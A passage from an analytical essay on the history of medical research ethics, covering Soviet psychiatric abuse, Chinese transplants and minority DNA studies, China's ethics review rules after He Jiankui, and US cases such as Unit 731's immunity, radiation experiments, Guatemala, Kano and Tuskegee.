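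Kosenko and Steger reject the criticism that the WPA's work on ethics was a diversion from the Soviet cases, because its code set out patients' rights and national societies later adopted similar codes. They are probably right about the code's long-term value, but it did not protect Soviet dissidents. Soviet psychiatrists also had no difficulty taking part in discussions of principle. Snezhnevsky himself attended a human rights seminar in Strasbourg in 1974.

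The Soviet society refused to cooperate with the new review committee. In January 1983 it resigned from the WPA, expecting to be expelled at that year's congress, and societies from several other socialist countries followed. Melvin Sabshin, then medical director of the American Psychiatric Association, later told Psychiatric News that the vote would have been close but he believed the Soviets would have lost.

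### The return in 1989

Soviet psychiatrists wanted to rejoin the WPA to restore their scientific respectability. Its president, Costas Stefanis, also wanted them back, because he thought the association had to represent psychiatrists from all countries. British and American psychiatrists doubted that Soviet practice had changed. The US State Department became involved too, and early in 1989 American psychiatrists went to the Soviet Union to examine patients.

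The WPA readmitted the Soviet society at its Athens congress later that year, on strict conditions. The Soviet delegation acknowledged that psychiatry had been used for political ends, promised a review of the victims' cases and agreed to let the WPA inspect.

The abuses continued after the censure of 1977 and after the society's exit in 1983, so isolation alone does not explain the change. Shyrokova connects it to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government was ending political repression generally. Exclusion probably helped by giving Soviet officials something to gain from admitting guilt. Pressure also worked in individual cases. The Soviet authorities released the dissident Leonid Plyushch after an international campaign, and his account of his treatment convinced many psychiatrists who had doubted the earlier reports.

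The change did not last in Russia, where courts have again sent some opponents of the government to psychiatric hospitals since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### Transplants in China

For years most organs transplanted in China came from executed prisoners, as a deputy health minister acknowledged in 2005. A person awaiting execution can hardly refuse freely, so international medical bodies do not accept a condemned prisoner's consent, even in writing. China began testing a voluntary donation programme in 2010 and announced that from January 2015 it would use only voluntary donors.

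From 2006 the Transplantation Society, the main international body for transplant specialists, refused presentations of research that involved prisoners' organs. Some journals adopted similar rules. But these rules depended on authors to say where the organs came from and on editors to ask.

The Australian ethicist Wendy Rogers and colleagues (2019) tested how well this worked in *Compliance with Ethical Standards in the Reporting of Donor Sources and Ethics Review*. They reviewed 445 papers on transplants in China, covering more than 85,000 operations:

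| What the paper failed or managed to report | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Did not say whether organs came from executed prisoners | 92.5% |
| Did not report that donors had consented | 99% |
| Reported approval by an ethics committee | 73% |

The high rate of committee approval is limited evidence that organ donors consented. A study of liver transplant outcomes enrols the recipients, so a committee could approve their consent forms without asking about the donors. Nineteen papers stated that no prisoners' organs were used, but these papers included 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no voluntary donation programme, so their assurances are hard to believe.

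### The retractions

Rogers and colleagues called for journals to retract the papers pending investigation, and *PLOS ONE* began doing so within months. Its editors asked authors for the source of the organs, the donors' causes of death and proof of consent. The *Retraction* (2019) of a paper on survival after liver transplants reports that the authors had claimed the organs were donated voluntarily with written consent but supplied no documents to prove it. The ethics committee of West China Hospital had approved the transplants. The hospital had helped build one protection by founding the Chinese trial register, yet its researchers failed to document donors' consent.

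Other authors gave different answers, or none. The *Retraction* (2019) of a hepatitis C study describes an approval dated after the researchers had begun recruiting participants. The study's first author said that the team had studied recipients and had nothing to do with donation. The *Retraction* (2019) of a paper on immune cells and organ rejection reports that its authors did not reply to questions about donors.

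The editors made the authors responsible for showing that the organs did not come from prisoners, and none of these notices proves that a particular organ did. The rule is reasonable for publication, because no one is entitled to space in a journal, but it can also penalise a researcher whose hospital will not release the donor's records.

The process is very slow and still going on. In August 2026 *Molecular Oncology* withdrew a 2012 paper about patients who had received livers between 2002 and 2007. Two hospitals' ethics committees had approved the study and the patients had consented, but the paper did not identify the source of the organs. The *Retraction* (2026) followed an outside organisation's complaint to the publisher about several articles. The editors also found duplicated graphs, so they might have withdrawn the paper even without the question about donors.

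### Has China stopped using prisoners' organs?

Specialists disagree about whether the reforms are real. Some leaders of the Transplantation Society have supported the Chinese officials behind them, arguing that isolation would weaken the reformers. Critics point to the official statistics. *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data casts doubt on the credibility of China's organ transplant reform* (Robertson, Hinde and Lavee, 2019) found that the reported annual numbers of voluntary donors fit a quadratic equation almost perfectly. Real numbers should fluctuate more, because donations depend on accidents, families' decisions and hospitals' capacity.

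This is good evidence that somebody adjusted or invented the national totals. It is weaker evidence about where the organs came from, because officials might inflate the success of a real programme. Outsiders would need to trace individual organs through hospital records to settle where they came from, and China has not allowed an independent inquiry to do that.

In 2022 the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation decided to refuse all transplant research involving organs or tissue from donors in China, instead of judging Chinese papers individually.

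### DNA from Uyghurs and Tibetans

Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the authorities in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, were collecting DNA from all residents aged 12 to 65. They took some of the samples during free medical check-ups. Meanwhile, Chinese forensic scientists, several with ties to the police, published studies of DNA from Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in international journals.

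Such studies have an ordinary scientific use. If a suspect's DNA matches a trace from a crime scene, a court needs to know how common that profile is in the local population. But the same data can also help the police identify people through their relatives. And residents who face detention for disobedience may not feel free to refuse a sample.

Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has asked journals to investigate many of these papers. In March 2021 he wrote to *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, and several members of its editorial board resigned that year over its handling of the complaint. In February 2024 the journal retracted 18 papers because the consent documents did not match the research. The review took nearly three years, although the editors only had to examine documents. They could not interview the people who gave the samples.

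The police keep the DNA they have collected even after a journal retracts a paper based on it. Suppliers can interfere with the collection itself. Thermo Fisher, an American company that makes equipment for DNA analysis, announced in 2019 that it would stop selling this equipment in Xinjiang, and it later ended such sales in Tibet too. This has limited effect if the police can buy from another supplier.

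### Why registration worked better

| | What the excluded party lost | Who could check the facts | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered trials | Publication in leading journals | Any reader with the register and the article | Conduct: far more registration, though often late |
| Soviet psychiatry | Membership and scientific standing | Soviet doctors at great risk; outsiders through leaks and emigrants | Conduct, but mainly after Gorbachev's reforms |
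| Chinese transplants | Papers and conference presentations | Hospitals and the state; editors could only request documents | Reporting; the change in organ sources is disputed |
| Minority DNA | Papers | Police and researchers; editors saw only the paperwork | The published record; no known effect on police collection |

The journals' rule changed behaviour within months, even though having one paper rejected is a smaller loss for a country's doctors than leaving a world association. The severity of the penalty therefore does not explain the difference. Researchers could comply with the rule by themselves, and anyone with internet access could check compliance by comparing two dates. But a Soviet psychiatrist who refused to diagnose a dissident risked his career or his freedom, and a Chinese surgeon could not create a national system of voluntary organ donation.

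The burden of proof also differed between the cases. In the WPA, the accusers needed evidence from inside a closed country and a majority in a vote that included societies dependent on Moscow. *PLOS ONE* needed neither, because it could demand documents and retract the paper if it did not receive them. Journals can therefore act on much less evidence than a membership body can, but their sanctions mainly affect the published record.

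A sanction is also more likely to change conduct if the excluded party can end it by behaving better. The WPA offered to readmit the Soviet society on conditions that outsiders could partly verify. Refusing all Chinese transplant research is easier than checking each case, and it is understandable after so many unanswered questions. But it gives surgeons no reason to keep better records, because those who can document every donor's consent are excluded along with those who cannot.

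## How did China build ethics review of medical research?

China took its main principles for research on people from international texts, but often tightened its rules only after a scandal. Hospitals set up the first ethics committees in the 1990s, partly to satisfy foreign research partners. The health ministry issued provisional rules for biomedical research in 2007 and binding ones in 2016. In 2023 the government extended the rules to universities after a university scientist used a forged approval to create the first gene-edited babies.

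### The first committees

From the 1980s, Chinese institutes ran joint projects with foreign partners on new drugs, fertility treatment and organ transplants. According to *The Chinese Ethical Review System and its Compliance Mechanisms* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2016), some of the partners' countries demanded ethics review, which inspired the first Chinese committees. Xiangya Hospital had a committee in 1994 and Peking Union Medical College Hospital in 1996. In March 1997 the health minister ordered medical research institutions to set up ethics committees. The foreign demands look like conditional access, since an institute that wanted the joint project had to accept the review.

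The cloned sheep Dolly had made bioethics a public and political topic in China, according to the Asian Bioethics Association's *ABA Country Report for China* (2003). In 1998 the health ministry issued interim guidance on ethical review, and China published its first good clinical practice (GCP) rules. The drug regulator's 1999 version required an ethics committee at every medical institution that conducted clinical trials. The regulator's later *Guiding Principles of Ethical Review of Drug Clinical Trials* cite international standards as a basis, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences.

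The GCP rules were of little use to people outside drug trials, such as villagers who gave blood for genetic research.

### Blood samples from Anhui

In the 1990s Xu Xiping, a Chinese-born researcher at the Harvard School of Public Health, led studies in Anhui, a largely rural province in eastern China. His teams took blood from villagers to look for genes that contribute to asthma, high blood pressure and other common diseases. The NIH and an American company, Millennium Pharmaceuticals, funded the studies. In December 2000 *The Washington Post* reported that some villagers had expected free medical care and had not understood why the researchers wanted their blood. Chinese journalists then investigated.

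The US oversight office OHRP examined Harvard's part in the studies. In 2002 it criticised the university's ethics review and the consent forms. It also found that researchers had changed studies without the review board's approval, for example by recruiting far more people than the board had allowed. That year Harvard's president, Lawrence Summers, told students in Beijing that the research had been wrong. OHRP closed the inquiry in 2003, after Harvard changed its procedures.

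American grant conditions already required consent and committee review, but these rules failed in Anhui. The inquiry into Harvard came only years after the villagers had given blood.

China had already begun to respond to foreign interest in its citizens' genes. The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Human Genetic Resources* (1998) banned anyone from collecting, selling or exporting genetic material without permission, and required government approval for international projects. The rules required consent from donors and their relatives for international projects but did not mention ethics committees, as *Laws and regulations on genetic research in China* notes. They also provided for keeping genetic information as a state secret. The rules were apparently meant mainly to stop foreigners from taking a national resource, although a Chinese team with a permit could wrong a villager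 as easily as a foreign team could.

### The trial measures of 2007

The first general regulations on research with people took another nine years of debate among scientists, bioethicists and officials, according to Qiu Renzong, a bioethicist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Some scientists wanted no constraints, so that China could catch up with richer countries faster. Qiu answered that ethical rules need not slow research, and pointed to a Chinese-American project that had successfully tested folic acid against birth defects. He also warned that Chinese science could lose its public support after a scandal like that of Hwang Woo-suk, the South Korean cloning researcher.

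The health ministry's *Measures for the Ethical Review of Biomedical Research Involving Humans (For Trial Implementation)* (2007) required institutions to set up ethics committees of at least five members, and required researchers to obtain consent, normally in writing. The measures referred to "recognised" principles of bioethics without naming a foreign text. A foreign team whose home committee had approved a study now also needed approval from a Chinese committee. When researchers published their work, they had to prove that a committee had approved it, much as foreign journals required.

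The penalties were vague. An offender's employer or the health authorities could impose unspecified punishments, criticise the researcher publicly, withdraw eligibility for prizes or stop the project. Britain's Medical Research Council compared the two countries and found relatively little inspection in China. It was also unclear how Chinese authorities would apply the existing sanctions.

From 2004, Harvard, Yale and other American universities held workshops with Chinese institutions to train researchers, officials and committee members in research ethics. Two years earlier, OHRP had faulted Harvard's own studies in China.

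### The golden rice study

In 2008 Guangwen Tang, a nutrition scientist at Tufts University, tested golden rice on primary school children in Hunan province. Golden rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children. Many Chinese people distrusted genetically modified food, but nobody told the parents that their children would eat it.

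Greenpeace exposed the study in 2012, after Tang and her Chinese co-authors had published it. Chinese investigators found that Tang had brought the cooked rice from the United States without declaring it. The parents had received only the last page of the consent form, which did not mention golden rice. The official inquiry found that 25 children ate the rice at one lunch, but according to some later accounts, 72 children ate it daily for three weeks.

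The authorities punished three Chinese collaborators, and families of children who had eaten the rice received 80,000 yuan each. Tufts found no sign of danger to the children's health but barred Tang from research on people for two years. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the authors could not show that a Chinese committee had properly approved the study or that the parents had seen the full consent form.

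The 2007 measures were already in force when the children ate the rice, and they required both consent and Chinese review, as did American rules. Each side may have relied on the other to check. The scandal changed conduct in at least one institution. Zhang and colleagues report that the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff had taken part in the study, began to require ethics review of all its experiments on people, with a strict veto, and to train its researchers every year.

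### Binding rules in 2016

The trial measures became a ministerial order, the *Measures for the Ethical Review of Biomedical Research Involving Humans* (2016). It raised the minimum committee size to seven and set out how to follow up approved studies. It also required committees to consider whether a study carried a "public opinion risk", a clause that can protect a hospital's reputation as easily as a patient. The golden rice affair may have prompted this clause, though the order gives no reason for it.

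*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* attributes the measures of 2007 and 2016 to growing investment in biomedical research and the influence of international standards. That is plausible for both, but it doesn't explain why the penalties stayed so mild. If a hospital did research without an ethics committee, officials first had to order it to correct the violation. They could fine it only if it missed the deadline, and by no more than 30,000 yuan (less than $5,000).

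The new order was also narrower than the trial measures, which had explicitly included research institutes. It applied only to medical and health institutions, so a university scientist who didn't work with a hospital could fall outside it.

### He Jiankui's forged approval

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the CCR5 gene in human embryos, because people without a working copy are resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already banned editing embryos for reproduction.

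According to the official investigation, which *Making sense of it all* quotes from the state news agency Xinhua, in June 2016 He Jiankui assembled a team that included foreigners, and from March 2017 he used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. Chinese rules did not allow people with HIV to use assisted reproduction, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests in their place. Twin girls were born by November 2018, and a third child in 2019.

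The public learned of the experiment in November 2018, when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found documents about it in the Chinese trial register. He Jiankui had registered the trial only that month, after the pregnancy had begun, so registration came too late to prevent the experiment, though it helped to expose him. Several American scientists had known earlier and had not reported him. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, an adviser to He Jiankui's company, had written that he would "rather not be kept in the loop".

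On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, a hundred times the largest fine in the 2016 measures. *Human genome editing* reports that two colleagues received lesser sentences. The offence was practising medicine without a licence, because the criminal code did not specifically cover implanting edited embryos. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* calls the law insufficient and notes that similar conduct could bring up to 10 years in prison in Britain and 20 in France.

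### The new law and the measures of 2023

China first closed the gap in the criminal law. An amendment in force since 1 March 2021 (*Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*) made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The new Civil Code also required research on human genes and embryos to respect ethics and public health. A new National Science and Technology Ethics Committee took charge of coordinating review, and its subcommittees later issued guidelines on genome editing, according to *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*.

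The forged papers also convinced the government that the review system itself was inadequate, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* explains. A committee cannot refuse a study it never receives, so the most relevant remedy is a small administrative change in the National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023), which it issued with three other government bodies. Before a study begins, the researcher, the committee and the institution must each upload their own information to a national system. In 2016 only the head of the project had to do so. An official can now notice when a researcher uploads an approval that the committee never entered, but not when the researcher uploads nothing.

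| | 2007 | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions named | Hospitals, research institutes, disease control and maternal health centres | Medical and health institutions | Medical and health institutions, universities, research institutes |
| Minimum committee size | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Votes needed for approval | Two thirds | Half | More than half |
| Follow-up of approved studies | Required, no interval | Required, by at least two members | At least every 12 months |
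| Vulnerable groups named | Children, pregnant women, people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness, prisoners, the poor and badly educated | Children, pregnant women, people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness | The 2016 groups, women after childbirth and the elderly |

Zhai Xiaomei, a Chinese bioethicist, told China Daily (2023) that Chinese review had always focused on protecting vulnerable groups and that the new text improved this protection. The table only partly supports her. The 2016 list dropped prisoners, who were the source of most transplanted organs in China for years, and poor and badly educated people, like many of the villagers in Anhui. Both later lists are open-ended, so a committee may still protect these groups, but its members now have to think of them without a prompt from the rules.

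The 2023 measures also exempt some low-risk research from review, such as studies that use only anonymised data. Research that involves state secrets must still go to a committee, either with the secrets removed or under a confidentiality agreement. If researchers cannot remove the secrets, they must not upload the study to the national system, so the public and most officials would have no record of it.

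In the South China Morning Post's *China's new bioethics guideline 'most comprehensive' since He Jiankui gene-edited baby scandal*, the sociologist Joy Zhang and the bioethicist Lei Ruipeng called the measures arguably China's most important national legislation on bioethics since 2018. Their legal rank is lower than that description suggests. A Chinese legal database classes them as a departmental regulatory document, whereas the 2016 text was a ministerial order. The older order also remains in force, which has confused committees, according to *A study on the normative path of ethics review in China*.

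### How well do the committees work?

Most of the evidence comes from small local surveys, conducted before 2016, that Zhang and colleagues collected. Hospital committees in Shanghai and Guangzhou generally had the required mix of members, but those in Guangzhou had too many administrators. Of 23 committees affiliated with Huazhong University of Science and Technology, only six had a member with a background in ethics. Many committees offered little regular training.

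In Fujian province, researchers examined 2,877 papers from leading hospitals on research that raised ethical questions, and found that only 21.8% reported passing ethics review. Some projects may have had approval that their papers didn't mention, so the true share could be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to be reassuring.

Follow-up was the weakest part of the system. Committees concentrated on the first application and often never looked at a study again, so they could miss a changed protocol or a new consent form. The 12-month limit addresses this. However, Wei and Xu (2024) point out in a commentary in *Chinese Medical Ethics* that the measures do not specify who should carry out the follow-up or how often officials should inspect the committees.

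Wei and Xu also doubt that committees can be independent when their money, offices and staff come from the institution whose research they judge. The 2023 measures forbid anyone to interfere with a committee's decisions, but they also let the institution appoint the committee's chair and change its members. If a hospital director wants to lead a profitable trial, the committee may legally reject it, but its members know that the hospital decides whether they stay on.

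Even hospitals willing to follow the rules interpreted them differently. Shenzhen's market regulator says in its commentary on the city's review standard (2024) that institutions lacked common procedures under the 2016 measures. The city began writing the standard in July 2018, four months before news of the gene-edited babies broke there.

### Ethics dumping

Chinese bioethicists often describe such cases as ethics dumping, but they don't blame only foreigners. Some point to Chinese researchers who believed that looser rules would help them overtake the West, and to universities that rewarded sensational papers. They also criticise weak committees, especially in private hospitals, where investors can pressure members.

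The term "ethics dumping" fits the case of the Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero, who looked for a partner in China for a head transplant that no European or North American country would have approved. Chinese health authorities stopped the plan. The term fits He Jiankui's experiment less well, because he was a Chinese scientist working in his own country with money he had raised himself, and it puts too much of the responsibility on his American advisers.

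The critics propose regional committees to train and assess hospital committees, and penalties with a clear basis in law. For high-risk work such as embryo editing, they recommend a Japanese procedure in which the national government must confirm a local committee's approval. They also want medical care and compensation for the victims. The 2023 measures provide for regional committees that hospitals can use if they lack a competent committee of their own. Wei and Xu add that people who belong to no institution can now buy laboratory equipment online and experiment by themselves, a problem that none of this solves.

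### Is consent a Western import?

Before 2007, the ministry had to decide whether to start from Confucian principles or from international guidelines written mostly by Western ethicists. Qiu favoured the guidelines. He argued that experts from many countries, including China, had debated them, and that respect for people, avoiding harm and justice are part of both Eastern and Western cultures. In support, he quoted Confucius as saying that people are similar by nature and differ by practice.

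Other Chinese scholars disagree. The philosopher Ruiping Fan, who teaches in Hong Kong, defends a Confucian view in which the family makes medical decisions together, and considers the Western emphasis on the individual foreign to that view. Deng Rui, of Shanxi Medical University, criticises international organisations for promoting a review system rooted in Western culture as a "universal ethics" (*The History, Status, and Dilemmas of Ethics Reviews*, 2010). But Deng is criticising the committee system, and a person can doubt that system and still believe that patients should be asked for their consent.

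In *On the Origins of Research Ethics*, the American bioethicist Craig Klugman also asks why China should follow Western philosophy. As a student, he attended a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and American delegates seemed to agree on a joint code of medical ethics, but the head of the Chinese delegation refused to sign it at the closing ceremony. Klugman concluded that the hosts had thought it rude to contradict their guests. His story is a good reason to distrust quick agreement between delegations, but it is not evidence of whether Chinese patients want to be asked.

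Qiu has the better argument on consent. Soviet Russia had its own consent rule, and the parents in Hunan were angry because nobody had told them what their children would eat. Family decisions are also compatible with individual consent, since the 1998 rules on genetic material required both. The cultural explanation for weak committees is even less convincing. *A study on the normative path of ethics review in China* attributes China's trouble in adapting a Western system to cultural differences, but also cites Western complaints about slow approvals and inconsistent decisions.

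### Pressure, competition or domestic politics?

Foreign pressure best explains why Chinese hospitals set up their first ethics committees. Hospitals wanted to join projects with foreign partners and, later, to publish their research, and both required ethics review. But the foreign partners could not ensure that the committees did good work, and in Anhui and Hunan the partners themselves broke the rules.

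Competition both hindered and encouraged regulation. The wish to catch up led some scientists to oppose regulation and probably encouraged He Jiankui, but the wish for a good scientific reputation gave the government a reason to regulate. Competition therefore explains some of the breaches well but is a poor explanation for the rules.

Domestic politics seems to have mattered most for the later national rules. The government acted fastest where it saw a threat to something it valued, such as control over genetic material in 1998 or public trust in Chinese science after 2018. It could also punish people whom no foreign regulator could reach, as with its order to check drug trial data in 2015. But the outrage over the gene-edited babies was worldwide, and without records of the government's discussions, nobody can tell how much of its concern was about opinion at home and how much was about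 opinion abroad.

China kept the foreign principles despite political rivalry. Its 2023 measures, written when relations with Washington were much worse than in 2016, require researchers to follow "internationally recognized ethical norms", while the 2016 measures had not mentioned international norms.

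## Why did the rules fail where they had been adopted?

The rules failed most often when a government wanted the research more than it wanted to protect the participants, or when researchers worked in a country where nobody was likely to stop them. In other cases a committee reviewed a harmful study and let it continue. Jonathan Moreno also warns that rules can gradually lose their force as the political order behind them decays.

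### Immunity for Unit 731

During the Second World War, a secret Japanese army unit near Harbin, in occupied China, deliberately infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and other diseases. Thousands died. After Japan's surrender, the Soviet Union held the unit's remaining facilities and some of its staff, but the Americans could question its leaders, including its founder, Shiro Ishii.

The United States gave Ishii and others immunity in exchange for their research data, according to Santa Clara University's *Post-War Cover-Up and Legacy*. The doctors handed over autopsy reports on their victims, which the historian Sheldon Harris later found in a US Army library. China Daily (2022), a state-owned newspaper, also cites an American intelligence report that circulated among policymakers on 1 August 1947. Less than three weeks later, American judges convicted German doctors of similar crimes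 and issued the Nuremberg Code.

The medical historian Susan Lederer, in *The Cold War and Beyond*, attributes the bargain to the coming confrontation with the Soviet Union. The US government wanted the data for its weapons programme, and a public trial would have revealed to the Soviets what the Americans had learned. It would also have revealed to the American public that its government had negotiated with these doctors instead of arresting them.

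In December 1949 the Soviet Union tried twelve members of the unit in Khabarovsk, according to a book described by the University of Virginia. The United States dismissed the trial as communist propaganda, although the confessions later proved largely accurate, according to the website Library of War. The dismissal was convenient, since taking the evidence seriously would have raised the question of where Ishii was. It also had some grounds, because Stalin's courts were known for false confessions and no neutral investigator had access to the prisoners. Few people in the West believed the Soviet evidence, and the United States had hidden its own.

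History News Network's *A New Look at Japan's Wartime Atrocities and a U.S. Cover-Up* reports that a museum at the site in Harbin now tells visitors that the United States spared the unit's leaders for national security reasons. Chinese visitors learn there that the country that wrote the Nuremberg Code did not apply it to the doctors who had experimented on people in China.

### A secret code of ethics

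The US Defense Department adopted the Nuremberg Code because it wanted to experiment on people. In 1949 its advisers argued that animal tests could not show how much radiation the crew of a planned nuclear-powered aircraft could tolerate. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear research, objected to human experiments, and the department gave up the idea in late 1950. The Air Force then paid a Houston hospital to observe cancer patients who were already receiving radiation, explaining that this was its only source of human data because top military authority had forbidden direct experiments.

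By 1952, fear of Soviet biological and chemical weapons had revived the debate, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997). A department lawyer, Stephen Jackson, proposed adopting the Nuremberg Code as policy. Another committee's secretary objected that a written policy would "focus unnecessary attention on the legal aspects of the subject", as Lederer reports.

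Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed the policy on 26 February 1953. It covered only research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, but within that field it was stricter than the Code. Volunteers had to consent in writing before a witness, the head of the Army, Navy or Air Force had to approve each experiment, and the policy banned experiments on prisoners of war.

The memorandum was also Top Secret. Wilson sent it to the heads of the three services, with copies to two other bodies. The next day, an official asked permission to copy it for five committees that dealt directly with such research, and the secretary's office refused. The secrecy may have been routine, since the department classified most papers on these weapons, but it kept researchers from reading the rule, so they could not follow it.

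The Army issued an unclassified version that June, but ACHRE found that it sent the policy to outside contractors only as a "nonmandatory guide". The Department of Defense found no evidence that the memorandum went below the Secretary of the Navy, although the Navy already had its own rule requiring volunteer subjects. In the Air Force, the memorandum can be traced only to a few senior offices.

The exemption for contractors mattered because universities did much of the research. From 1960, doctors at the University of Cincinnati gave whole-body radiation to about 90 cancer patients, most of them Black, while the Pentagon paid to study the effects. *Metabolic Changes in Humans Following Total Body Irradiation*, by the lead doctor, Eugene Saenger, names the Defense Atomic Support Agency as the sponsor. ACHRE found that some patients in whole-body radiation studies developed acute radiation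 sickness and died soon afterwards. It could not review the individual medical histories, so it did not determine whether the radiation had hastened their deaths.

A consent rule is also useless if nobody calls the activity an experiment. ACHRE identified six research projects on people at American atomic bomb tests, but the military had clearly treated only two of them as human research at the time.

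### Why did risk review work better than consent?

The AEC had two rules for research on patients but carried out only one. From 1947, a hospital that wanted radioactive isotopes from the agency had to set up a committee of at least three experts to review the risks, and an AEC subcommittee reviewed them again. ACHRE found that hospitals widely followed this procedure. In November 1947 the AEC also required "informed consent in writing" before doctors gave patients harmful substances. ACHRE found no evidence that the agency wrote this requirement into its contracts, and the material the agency sent to isotope users did not mention it.

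The most likely explanation is that hospitals needed a committee to receive isotopes but lost nothing by not having consent forms. The committees also protected doctors and nurses from radiation, so staff had their own reasons to want them. No similar review existed for external radiation, the kind used in Cincinnati.

A consent note in a patient's chart can mean little, as Elmer Allen's case shows. Allen, a 36-year-old railway porter, was one of 18 patients whom doctors injected with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. He received his injection in San Francisco after the Atomic Energy Commission had begun to ask for written evidence of consent. Two doctors noted in his chart that they had explained the experiment and that he had agreed. But the same directive allowed such experiments only if the patient might benefit, and Lederer writes that Allen's doctors expected no benefit. Allen's daughter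 disputes that he agreed.

The AEC kept the wartime experiments secret partly because it feared bad publicity and lawsuits. In 1947 its medical review board made informed consent a condition for declassifying an experiment, and officials apparently used this condition to keep secret some experiments in which doctors had not obtained consent, according to ACHRE.

Most of the experiments were much less dangerous than the plutonium injections. ACHRE's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974, most of which used small tracer doses that probably did no physical harm.

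Some military researchers did obtain consent. From 1954 the Army recruited 2,200 soldiers, many of them Seventh-day Adventists who refused to bear arms, for tests of defences against biological weapons. They signed forms warning of possible injury or death, and more men volunteered than the Army could use. This account comes partly from a doctor who directed the research, but it is consistent with ACHRE's finding that consent was more common with healthy volunteers. Hospital patients often did not know they were part of an experiment, so they could not refuse as healthy soldiers could.

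### Guatemala, 1946–1948

Researchers from the US Public Health Service deliberately exposed about 1,300 Guatemalan prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid without asking for their consent. They wanted to test ways of preventing infection. Guatemalan officials cooperated.

The team's leader, John Cutler, had previously helped to infect prisoners in Terre Haute, Indiana, with gonorrhoea, but those prisoners had volunteered and signed consent forms. This is unusually good evidence that distance mattered, because the same agency and some of the same researchers asked for consent at home but not abroad. They also knew the difference, since a colleague wrote to Cutler that the surgeon general, Thomas Parran, had said such an experiment would be impossible in the United States.

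Working abroad protected the researchers from scrutiny at the time, and the study remained almost unknown until the historian Susan Reverby found Cutler's papers. The US government apologised in 2010, and a presidential commission condemned the experiments the following year. In 2012, more than 60 years after the experiments, an American court dismissed the victims' claim against the government because the law does not allow such claims for injuries suffered abroad.

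### Pfizer's trial in Kano

In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic in northern Nigeria, the American company Pfizer tested its new antibiotic trovafloxacin at a hospital in Kano. Five of the roughly 100 children given trovafloxacin died, as did six of the roughly 100 given ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic. Others survived with disabilities, though meningitis itself can cause these.

According to Coleman and Bouësseau's *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (2008), the families' lawsuit alleged that the children in the comparison group received too little ceftriaxone, that nobody told parents that effective treatment was available outside the study, and that the Nigerian approval was forged. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and said that parents had agreed orally and that the trial had saved lives. The similar numbers of deaths in the two groups do not settle the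 dispute, because if the comparison group did receive too little ceftriaxone, the new drug would have looked better than it was.

Pfizer had a letter dated 28 March 1996 saying that the ethics committee of a Kano teaching hospital had approved the trial, but the hospital had no such committee at the time. In 2001 *The Washington Post* reported that the trial's lead Nigerian investigator acknowledged that his office had written the letter about a year later and backdated it. The ethics review had apparently never taken place. He Jiankui later also used a forged approval to get past Chinese hospitals' rules.

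In 2009 an American appeals court let the families sue in the United States, ruling that international law forbids medical experiments without consent. Later that year Pfizer settled with the state of Kano for $75 million without admitting wrongdoing. Up to $35 million was for participants and their families. The Nuremberg principle did therefore cost Pfizer money, but the families had to wait 13 years and find a foreign court willing to hear them.

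### The panel that let Tuskegee continue

In 1966 the US surgeon general ordered every institution with a Public Health Service grant to review its research on people. The order did not cover the service's own projects, including the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service in San Francisco, wrote to object to the study, resigned in 1967 and wrote again the next year. The director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which by then ran the study, saw a potential public relations problem and convened a panel of experts in 1969.

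According to Lederer, Eugene Stollerman was the only member of the panel who had not known about the study before, and the only one who insisted that the government had a duty to treat the men. The others voted to continue the study. They thought they could not get informed consent from poor, badly educated men, and proposed to ask the county's medical society instead. Its members, by then mostly Black doctors, agreed to help and promised not to knowingly give the men antibiotics.

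The men could surely have understood that they had syphilis and that penicillin would cure it. The panel failed because the CDC chose its members, most of whom already knew the study and had presumably grown used to it. A newspaper report ended the study three years later.

### Do ethics committees protect anyone?

Carl Coleman, an American law professor, and Marie-Charlotte Bouësseau of the WHO argue that hardly anyone has checked whether research ethics committees work. Inspectors and accreditation bodies check whether a committee has the right members, follows its procedures and keeps good minutes. A committee can pass on every point and still misjudge the risks of a study. Coleman and Bouësseau fear that such checks make reviews worse, because members spend their time on the wording of consent forms, which become longer and harder to understand.

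They think review is of some use. In a country with no oversight, any committee forces researchers to write a protocol and makes it harder to enrol people without asking them. They doubt how well committees judge the studies that pass this basic test. Committee members may have to judge a project run by a friend or by a professor who decides on their promotion. In a poor country, they may also worry that a foreign sponsor will take its trial elsewhere.

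Coleman and Bouësseau would measure whether review improves participants' understanding and experience, changes their decisions about joining, reduces the risks of research, and leads to more research that the local community needs. They would also check whether researchers follow the committee's instructions. A hospital could test understanding cheaply by giving some volunteers the researcher's original consent form and others the committee's revised version, then asking both groups the same questions.

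Injuries are much harder to measure. Suppose that without review, one participant in 1,000 suffers a serious, avoidable injury, and that committees prevent half of these injuries. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 47,000 participants in each of two groups. One group would also have to take part in unreviewed research, which is illegal in many countries.

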